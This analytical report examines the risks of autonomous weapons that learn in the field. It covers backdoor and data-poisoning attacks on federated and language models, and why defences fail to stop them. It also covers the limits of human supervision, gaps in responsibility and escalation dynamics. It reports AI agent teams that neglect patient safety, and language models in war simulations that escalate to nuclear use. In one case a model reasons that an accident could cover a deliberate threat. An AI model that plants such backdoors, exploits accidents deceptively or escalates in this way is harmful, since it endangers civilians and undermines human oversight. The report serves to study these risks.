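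Corrupting an unsupervised model changes how it represents its inputs, such as the 64 numbers that Thornton and Jakubisin's encoder produces for each signal. A backdoor might give signals with a certain trigger similar numbers to friendly ones while barely changing the average reconstruction error. Because the data is unlabelled, nobody would see a wrong answer until someone named the groups or added a classifier. Freezing the model doesn't remove the backdoor. Qian and colleagues froze the shared model after training, and the classifiers they built on it still inherited the backdoor.

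Systems that look for unusual activity learn what normal data looks like and raise an alarm when something differs, so they usually need clean training data. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) notes that contaminated data makes them worse at detection. If an enemy is already transmitting when a network of radios begins learning, the radios may learn to treat the enemy's signals as normal.

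Qian and colleagues found that existing defences, including Krum and the trimmed mean, were not enough against their backdoors. For a given picture, the hostile models tended to agree with the other models more than honest models did, so they weren't outliers. This was because the hostile machines were all set up for the same aim.

*EmInspector* turns this into a check that needs no labels. The server gives every machine's model the same small set of pictures and compares how the models represent them. It then rejects models that agree with the rest suspiciously often. The check stopped the backdoors in many of the tests, but it also rejected 35 percent of honest machines when there was no attacker. The simulated radios that used relays lost 21 percent of their updates to bad links. If a similar check rejected 35 percent of the remaining updates, only about half of all updates would reach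 the shared model.

Attacks have also continued to improve. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *HPE*, report a backdoor for federated learning without labels that got past several existing defences. Researchers have tested most such attacks on models that later receive labels for a specific task. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) points out that researchers have paid less attention to models that form groups, which is what the simulated radios do.

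### When clean data strengthens the poison

Averaging is supposed to help because many honest contributions dilute a few bad ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which dilution had the opposite effect.

In one experiment, researchers took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in one corner and wrongly labelled as 7. They then put the patch on other digits that had never carried it in training. The network read 9.8 percent of these as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

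The likely reason is that, in the poisoned images alone, the label could depend on either the shape of the digit or the patch. The clean images show the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch can explain why the poisoned images are labeled 7.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with data that looked harmless. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A person checking the lists would have found no German in them. A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time.

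These experiments used two small language models and a digit classifier, not a military system. They also mixed the data in one place, so they don't show that the effect survives when separate machines train on their own data and share updates. But the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and a fleet's uncompromised machines would supply plenty of similar data. A force that tests each machine's contribution separately could therefore approve all of them and still end up with a backdoor. It would also need to test the combined model, but might not know which trigger to look for.

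### The EdgeAgentX test

The test closest to a military network is Ray's simulation of EdgeAgentX, in which 20 radios learn to relay messages. Two of them sent false updates during training, and an enemy later jammed part of the network intermittently. Compared with a run without attacks, the network's performance fell by about 5 percent with its defences on and about 20 percent with them off.

The defences were a filter for suspicious updates, training under simulated jamming and other disruption, and secure communications. Ray tested them together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Much of the benefit might have come from the training against jamming, and the result would then be weak evidence of resistance to poisoning. Ray also describes runs in which up to a fifth of the radios were compromised, but gives figures only for runs with a tenth compromised, and doesn't say whether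 the malicious updates were disguised.

The radios' reward also falls when service gets worse, so harmful updates eventually become noticeable. A fleet learning to recognise targets without labels has no such signal, so the test is weak evidence that the same defences would protect it.

### Is a frozen model any safer?

Advocates of field learning can reply that a frozen model is vulnerable too. An enemy who captures one drone can study its model for weeks, find a paint scheme or decoy that fools it, and use the same trick against every identical drone. This is realistic, since Ukrainian experts could read target types from the unencrypted computer of a Russian Molniya drone. A frozen model can't adapt to the trick, and an enemy may also have poisoned its training data before deployment.

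Constant changes to a fleet's model make it harder to study, because a captured copy soon goes out of date, but they don't necessarily correct the weakness. A drone that attacks a decoy gets no label marking the target as fake. If it learns by becoming more confident in its own answers, each decoy could make the next one more convincing.

Field learning also leaves most of the frozen model's weaknesses in place. An enemy can still poison the original training data, or capture a drone and look for tricks to use before the next update. The enemy can now influence the updates as well. A decoy that fools a frozen drone causes one mistake at a time, and engineers who recover the footage can reproduce the mistake with the same model. If a learning fleet trains on data corrupted by the decoy, the effects can spread to machines that never saw it, and the model that made the first mistake may no longer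 exist by the time anyone investigates.

The risk that an enemy will study a model is therefore a good reason to update it often, but not necessarily to let machines update themselves. Engineers who retrain a model every two weeks also give the enemy less time to study each version before it changes. They can inspect the new data, discard anything from a captured drone and test the new model before fielding it, though they could still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

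## What can a human supervisor still see and stop?

A supervisor has to notice faults while the machines are in use, whereas engineers who retrain a model between missions can take days to look for them. To notice a fault and act on it, the supervisor needs a link to the machines, enough time to decide, an understanding of how the machines currently behave, and a working means of stopping them. The table shows how distance, jamming, large numbers of machines and learning in the field weaken each of these.

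| Requirement | Distance | Jamming | Numbers | Field learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link | Weakens the signal | Can cut it completely | Machines compete for radio capacity | Model updates use capacity too |
| Enough time | Adds delay | Forces machines to repeat messages | Requests form a queue | Each update is one more thing to check |
| Understanding | The supervisor sees only what the sensors send | Status reports go out of date | Nobody can follow every machine | Experience with the old model may mislead |
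| A means of stopping | The order arrives later | The order may not arrive | The order must reach every machine | Halting an attack leaves the faulty model in place |

A supervisor can run out of time even with a good link. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to decide and the link adds two, a drone flying at 30 metres per second has to request approval at least 360 metres from the target, where its camera may not yet show what the target is.

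Stopping a fleet is harder than stopping one machine. If each of 50 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving an order to stop, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Sending the order twice raises that to 88 percent if the failures are independent, but a jammer would probably block both messages to the same drones. Designers could instead let drones attack only while they are receiving a signal to continue. Losing the link would then stop an attack, but an enemy could disarm the fleet by jamming the signal.

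### How many machines can one person supervise?

If 50 machines each need one ten-second decision a minute, they create 500 seconds of work a minute. One person has only 60 seconds, so the fleet needs at least nine supervisors, even if the requests arrive evenly and nobody pauses. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping each supervisor within that limit, or 42 seconds of work a minute, raises the number needed to twelve.

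Cummings and Mitchell start from a standard formula for the number of machines one person can handle, called fan-out:

FO = NT / IT + 1

NT is neglect time, how long a machine can manage alone before its performance drops too far. IT is interaction time, how long a person needs to put it right. With 50 seconds of neglect time and ten of interaction time, one person can handle six machines. But a machine may also have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT:

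FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of ten seconds lowers the number of machines one person could handle from 6 to 3.5, or three in practice, so the fleet would need 17 supervisors.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which each operator supervised four highly automated drones attacking air defences. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones an operator could supervise by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed their attention. The number still fell by 36 percent when the drones handled routine matters and operators dealt only with exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

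Field learning creates another difficulty, because the formula works only if somebody can tell when a machine's performance has dropped. The roadside camera that began to classify vans as military would have raised no exception, so its supervisor would have had no reason to check it.

Experiments give very different numbers for how many drones one person can supervise, because the tasks differ. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, gave operators of the ScanEagle, a small US surveillance drone, four simulated aircraft with engine failures and other emergencies. Five of the six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one aircraft, and some errors went unnoticed. McGuire and Monarrez say that a person can control up to twelve drones when the drones are more autonomous, but far fewer when they need more help. Brinkmann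 reported in *Aerospace America* that, after tests at NASA's Langley centre, researchers said more than four aircraft per person would be a problem. One of them added that the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

Problems are especially demanding for a supervisor when they arise together. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people watched scenarios with several drones and rated how hard they had to work. Median scores were 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, but about 85 in two where several events coincided and at least one drone responded wrongly. Average scores hide these moments, which are likely to matter most in combat.

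Sudden changes in the size of a swarm can also affect how well people monitor it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it compared with clips in which the number had stayed the same. After a small reduction, people still reported a higher workload than usual for that number of drones.

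The task was artificial, since software can easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues say operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. But a military swarm could also change size abruptly, for instance when reinforcements arrive or half its drones regain contact after jamming.

### Approving plans instead of actions

One person can supervise a much larger fleet by approving goals or areas instead of each action. DARPA tried this in its OFFSET programme, which tested swarms at US Army training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of a "swarm commander" during the final exercise. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.

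In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that the commander chose from prepared "plays", as a quarterback does in American football, and adjusted them to the situation instead of steering the vehicles. The vehicles handled many of the details, and a drone with a low battery could call its own replacement. The commander was overloaded for three to five minutes at a time, typically in stressful conditions such as winds of 29 miles per hour. Other team members charged batteries and set up the vehicles.

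If the 50 machines are divided into five groups and the supervisor spends one minute approving a plan for each group, approvals take five minutes in every ten. Approving every action separately would take 5,000 seconds, or more than 83 minutes, for each ten-minute period.

However, each approval now covers 100 decisions that the supervisor has not seen. If 2 percent of them are wrong, each approval includes two mistakes on average. The workload and completed missions in the OFFSET exercise show that the commander could keep the swarm working, but they do not show how many individual errors the commander would have caught.

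A plan also has to mean the same thing throughout the period it covers. If the fleet updated its model every ten seconds, as Thornton and Jakubisin's radios do, the meaning of "military vehicle" could change 60 times in the ten minutes before the supervisor approved the next plan. The OFFSET commander chose from plays that people had prepared, so a familiar play made it easier to predict what the vehicles would do.

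A force could have its supervisor approve routine movement as a plan and each attack separately. Reviewing five attack requests every ten minutes, at 20 seconds each, would raise the supervisor's busy time from 50 to 67 percent, just below the level at which performance suffers. This is sensible if attacks are rare and the link keeps working.

DARPA's CODE programme let one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and no satellite navigation, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. During a communications outage, the commander cannot see what the aircraft are doing and has to rely on the plan they were originally given.

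### Do supervisors trust the machine too much?

Even a supervisor with time and a good link may approve a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily. Both can kill. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft, and crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, by the account in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

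Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each person went through the same procedure:

1. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times.
2. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
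3. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested or as still being tested.
4. They could keep their answer or change it.

The main analysis used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public, but these totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets were still less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, but following one in twelve wrong recommendations is a high rate if the recommendation is to attack.

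Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because the number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from people's confidence in their first answer.

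The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction between the two. The cadets' distinction makes sense for a frozen model, but if a fleet learns in the field, the version that was extensively tested may no longer be the one in use.

The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is the mistake the drifting camera could lead them to make. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey, not officers in combat, and the public had taken the test three years before the cadets did.

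That public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The probability that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include both good and bad advice, and they compare different people instead of following the same people through training. They are still a reason to worry that a short course might make operators more confident in a system without teaching them its limits.

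### The reliability-oversight paradox

A more reliable system is not necessarily easier to supervise. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, warns that people's attention may wane when they only monitor displays, and that their skills may decay. It cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that fails more often keeps people alert.

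Vasankari calls a version of this problem the "reliability-oversight paradox". Before a force will field an autonomous system, people have to believe it is extremely reliable, perhaps better than a person. But law and ethics also require a person to question its decisions, and people have little reason to question a system they believe is nearly always right. Too much distrust cancels the system's advantage, while an operator who trusts it too much becomes a "surrogate scapegoat", blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of preventing.

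A hypothetical system makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions. A supervisor who checks every decision catches five of the errors but also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the correct decisions, or about 200. If every mistake counts equally, supervision has raised the total from ten to about 205.

Vasankari proposes that people support the system instead of second-guessing everything it does. This would take three changes in attitude: accepting the limits of human thinking, comparing AI with what people actually achieve instead of with perfection, and judging the results rather than the technology. The operator's main question would then be "Does he or she know something the system does not?" For instance, a supervisor who has heard that a road closure is sending delivery vans past the camera can pass that on, even if they are no better than the camera at recognising vehicles.

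Asking supervisors for missing context makes good use of their knowledge and is more realistic than asking them for constant suspicion. But Vasankari's proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in an experiment. A simple count of errors can also mislead, because a drone that wrongly holds fire may get another chance, but nothing can undo the killing of a family in a van. Blocking 200 correct attacks to prevent five wrong ones could therefore be justified. A supervisor can also provide context while keeping a veto. Vasankari discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did both in 1983 when he used knowledge that a missile warning system lacked to judge its warning false, and declined to treat it as real.

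Learning in the field also makes it harder for the operator to support the system. To supply what it lacks, the operator needs some idea of what it already takes into account, and that changes as the model learns. How the model's performance compares with a human's is also least certain when the enemy has just done something new, because nobody has measured how well either the person or the updated model handles it.

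### When an operator's experience is out of date

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can properly assess a system's reliability without considering who uses it and in what context. An update that improves the machine can still make the operator and machine perform worse together if the operator keeps checking for the old weaknesses.

The drone in the earlier example misclassified 50 of every 1,000 vehicles, all in fog. If its operator checks the foggy images and catches 80 percent of the mistakes, the operator misses ten. If learning in the field then reduces the mistakes to 30, with five in fog and 25 in clear weather, an operator who still checks only the foggy images catches four and misses 26.

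The operator could discover the new weakness by checking clear images too, but if one in 100 is wrong, the operator has to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. At ten seconds each, that takes 50 minutes.

A force could therefore judge an update by its new mistakes as well as its total number of mistakes. Software can run both versions on stored images and count the cases that only the old version gets right. In this example there are 25, so a commander might refuse the update, or accept it only after the crew had practised with the new version. Both options require a pause in learning, which is easier to arrange between missions than during one.

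### What people can fix before launch

If supervision may fail during a mission, humans must do more of it beforehand. Some weapons in development let operators define the targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. A commander could also limit the mission's duration, the number of attacks and what the machine may learn.

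| Limit | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside a two-kilometre square | Civilians may enter it, and jamming may mislead the drone about its position |
| Duration | Stop attacking after 20 minutes | The situation can change sooner |
| Target type | Attack only armoured vehicles | The model may misclassify a vehicle |
| Number of engagements | Attack at most twice | Both attacks may be mistakes |
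| Permitted learning | Improve steering, but keep the target model frozen | The drone can't learn to recognise new targets |

These limits work best together. If one civilian vehicle enters an area every five minutes on average, a drone that may attack for 20 minutes will encounter about four, while one that may attack for two hours will encounter about 24. A timer on the drone can also end the mission without a link, so jamming can't stop it from working. Limits on the number of attacks are harder to apply to a fleet. If 50 drones lose contact with one another and each is allowed two attacks, they could make 100 attacks in total.

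The machine's learning should have its own limit because it can undermine the limit on target type. The software that enforces all five limits therefore has to be separate from anything the machine can change by learning.

Whether such limits leave a person in control is partly a philosophical question. The idea that a person's involvement must make a real difference is usually called "meaningful human control". On one account that Vasankari describes, people must make informed and conscious decisions, have enough information about the weapon, the target and the context to act lawfully, and be properly trained to use a weapon that has been tested in realistic conditions. Someone who carefully sets the limits of a short mission might meet these requirements, but someone who presses a button every ten seconds without understanding the request would not.

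*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to approve every action. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. The camera fails the first condition once its behaviour depends on a vehicle's length instead of whether the vehicle is military. It fails the second if nobody understands how the category changed.

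### Who is responsible for what a machine has learned?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could leave nobody to hold responsible. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough to be blamed fairly, and the machine can't take responsibility either. Matthias thought society would have to either face this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

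Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Sparrow held that waging war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and considered three candidates. The programmers can't fairly be held responsible for choices they neither made nor could predict. The commander's order did not determine whom the weapon would attack. The weapon itself can't be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

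The main reply is that a commander who knows a weapon may behave unpredictably still controls whether to launch it, and is responsible for that decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the view that operators remain responsible for the damage, including for how well they assessed the risks beforehand. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, reports that Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, took a similar position in 2023, saying that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". States can also be held responsible for what their forces do, even if no individual is guilty.

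This reply works well against the claim that nobody did anything wrong, because someone can be at fault for taking a reckless risk without knowing who the victim will be. The reply works less well if it only assigns blame by rank. A rule can name a responsible officer for every attack, but that officer may have been told that the weapon was reliable, had no way to check, and received no warning that its model had changed. The officer would then be the scapegoat Vasankari describes, while the people who approved the design escaped blame.

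The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a weaker example of the responsibility gap than they may seem. Matthias's argument doesn't apply directly, because there is no evidence that the Russian drone's model changed in use. Sparrow's argument fits better, because the drone apparently selected its own final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". But a gunner who shells a petrol station doesn't choose individual victims either. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, with no link for calling it back. The danger to civilians was foreseeable, so those who planned, approved and launched the attack can be blamed for taking that risk, and Russia can be held responsible as a state.

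Finding out who those people were and what they knew is still difficult. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also points out that when a jammed drone flies out of sight, nobody may be able to verify what it detected or attacked. This lack of evidence does not show that nobody was responsible, and a protected recording on the drone could reduce the problem if somebody recovered it.

Field learning would make the case harder. Suppose engineers had trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, and a fleet update during the flight had caused it to classify buses as tanks too. The operator would have approved an attack on tanks, and the engineers would have tested a model that did not make this mistake. Matthias's argument would then be a strong reason not to blame either of them for the specific error. But whoever decided to let the target model change without a check could still be responsible for the risk.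 If the commander had ordered the target model to stay frozen and engineers had secretly left learning on, most of the blame would move to the engineers.

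## Could learning systems start or widen a war?

After a machine attacks the wrong target, the other side has to decide how to interpret the attack, usually long before anyone works out who was to blame. A conflict can escalate, increasing in intensity or scope, even if nobody wants it to. A machine may attack by accident, or a commander may order an attack without expecting the other side to react so strongly.

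Systems that learn in the field could contribute to escalation by three routes:

- Machines attack something by mistake, and the other side takes the attack for a deliberate act.
- Opposing systems react to each other so fast that the fighting grows before people can stop it.
- Leaders expect to have no time to think later, so they strike early or hand decisions to machines in advance.

The trouble could begin inside one side's own group of machines.

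### Tactics nobody planned

Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a group's members without the designers having specified it. In the hide-and-seek experiment that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated players in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but each side's new tactic gave the other a reason to find an answer:

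1. The seekers chased, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together into shelters and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. After 10 million more, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
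6. The hiders began locking all the boxes before they built.

The researchers had expected the fourth step to be the last. Riding a box worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The seekers had found a move that the rules allowed but the designers hadn't thought of.

A fleet with a badly chosen goal could also start or widen a war. If its score rises whenever an enemy radar stops transmitting, it can raise the score by attacking the radar or by cutting power to the whole district, including the hospital. Limits on where and how often the fleet can attack wouldn't prevent this.

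But a fleet is unlikely to discover such tactics from scratch in the field. At 1,000 missions a day, it would take 68 years to complete 25 million missions and more than 1,000 years to complete 380 million. A computer can play over 100 million simulated games in a day and a half, so surprises are more likely to appear during training, when people can look for them. A fleet that already has useful skills might need far fewer missions to combine them in a new way, but nobody has measured how many. The players also learned from a reward, so the experiment is weak evidence about radios that only learn to group unlabelled signals.

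Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, argues in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (2024) that weapons able to communicate without people will work out unscripted tactics together. Some of these tactics could escalate a war, for instance by destroying communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Klare also doubts that a rule such as "return to base if you lose contact" would hold, because the weapons' "group-mind" might override it.

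Klare's strongest point is the one about communications, and it holds even if swarms never develop a group mind. A commander who orders a swarm to destroy every radar in an area may not know that one of them also warns of nuclear attack. Klare's claim about overriding rules is weaker. If the rules run in separate software that learning can't change, the swarm has no obvious way to remove them, just as the hide-and-seek players never rewrote their simulator. A more realistic danger is that the swarm learns a tactic that is within the rules but still has terrible results.

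A weapon can strike the wrong target without inventing new tactics. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) describes a December 2020 test in which two American weapons chose from a playbook that people had programmed. The weapons had little room to improvise, but they still hit the wrong target.

### When every machine does only its own job

A group can also do harm because none of its members steps in. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help instead, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents.

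In one experiment, versions of Claude had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

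The teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's when both used Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's safety on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its safety on another.

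Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down what safety required.

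In a swarm, one drone might detect a ship, another rank it as a target and a third attack it. All three could do their jobs correctly without any of them checking whether the ship belongs to a country that isn't in the war. A safety lead could make that check, but it would need a link to the other drones, and the enemy could shoot it down. Srinivasan and colleagues studied frozen language models that wrote software, so their results can't show how often a learning swarm would fail in this way. The results are still a good reason to test a swarm as a whole instead of approving it drone by drone.

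### An accident that looks like an order

If such a swarm sinks a neutral or enemy ship by mistake, the ship's government sees the attack but not the cause. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, included this problem in a simulated nuclear crisis. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

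Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. In one, GPT-5.2 chose a large but limited nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into all-out nuclear war. The models also tried to exploit accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. If rivals think this way, each has less reason to believe the other when an escalation really is accidental.

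Field learning could make it harder for a government to prove that an attack was an accident, because the government may no longer have the model that made the mistake. It could still apologise, pay compensation or ground the fleet. Grounding the fleet would probably be the most convincing, because a government planning further attacks would be reluctant to do it.

### How an exchange could grow

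Once both sides are shooting, a simple model shows how the way they respond affects what happens next. Each side answers a provocation with r times its strength, so after n replies the strength is

xₙ = rⁿ × x₀

where x₀ is the strength of the first provocation. If x₀ is 100 and both sides respond at 0.9, the replies have strengths of 90, 81 and 73, and the twentieth is about 12. If both have learned to respond at 1.2, the replies are 120, 144 and 173, and the twentieth is over 3,800.

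When the two sides respond at different rates, the exchange dies out if the product of their rates is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Rates of 1.2 and 0.8 give 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies out. Rates of 1.2 and 0.9 give 1.08, so it grows by 8 percent with every pair of replies. One side's restraint can therefore end an exchange if it more than offsets the other side's escalation.

Learning could also change the rate during the exchange. Say both sides start at 0.9, and each reply raises the rate by 0.02 because stronger replies seem to work better. The strength falls from 100 to 73 by the fifth reply, stays there for the sixth, and then rises past 100 at the twelfth. Someone who saw only the first six replies would reasonably think the danger was passing. The twelve replies take two minutes at ten seconds each, while at one reply a day leaders would have almost two weeks to step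 in.

The model shows a mechanism but cannot be used to make predictions, because nobody has measured r for any weapon, a single number cannot capture the strength of a real attack, and real forces run out of ammunition. Learning could also lower the rate if the system's goal rewarded restraint. Designers could cap the rate at 0.9, but the cap would work only if the system correctly estimated the strength of each attack.

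Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and an early enthusiast for swarms, compares a runaway exchange between machines to a stock market "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges can pause trading when this happens, but in a war there is no neutral authority with the power to pause the fighting. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions such "flash wars" among the feared effects of military AI.

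The comparison with trading fits some weapons much better than others. Trading programs can respond in a fraction of a second, while a drone flying at 30 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover three kilometres. Jamming and cyberattacks are closer to trading in speed, and jammers are also among the most plausible systems to learn in the field. A contest between jammers might not kill anyone directly, but it could leave each government unable to see what the other was doing.

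### The RAND wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, tried out a conflict between partly automated forces in a wargame published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and its allies all had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, gives an account of the main moves:

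1. American and Japanese ships held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began attacking shipping with submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
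4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleet, which withdrew with casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering attacks on China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. China may have thought attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk, but the United States and Japan eventually found them unacceptable. The first deadly attack came from the side where people made most of the decisions.

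This was an exploratory game in which people acted out what future machines might do, and its outcome depended on who was playing. It is reasonable evidence that people misread automated forces, but no machine in it learned. Learning in the field would probably make the misreading worse, because each update would make a rival's past experience of the system less useful. Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, which works only if the other side can tell how autonomous those systems are.

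### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which language models play national leaders or advise them. The models' weights stay fixed during these experiments, and the models choose between policies instead of targets. The results are therefore relevant to the advice a government might get after an incident, but hardly relevant to how a learning swarm would behave.

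In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models play eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, most escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The researchers acknowledge that the models' behaviour probably depended on the wording of the instructions.

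People might also escalate in a crisis, so it is useful to compare models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

That sensitivity also makes the problem easier to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the peaceful version of the 14-day game with a small model that had little safety training. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting, cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent. The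 study tested one model, with ten runs per setting, so other models may respond differently.

The newer models Payne tested also escalated readily. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its aggression in the next move only 25 percent of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any. GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation was 175 in scenarios without a deadline and 900 in those with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

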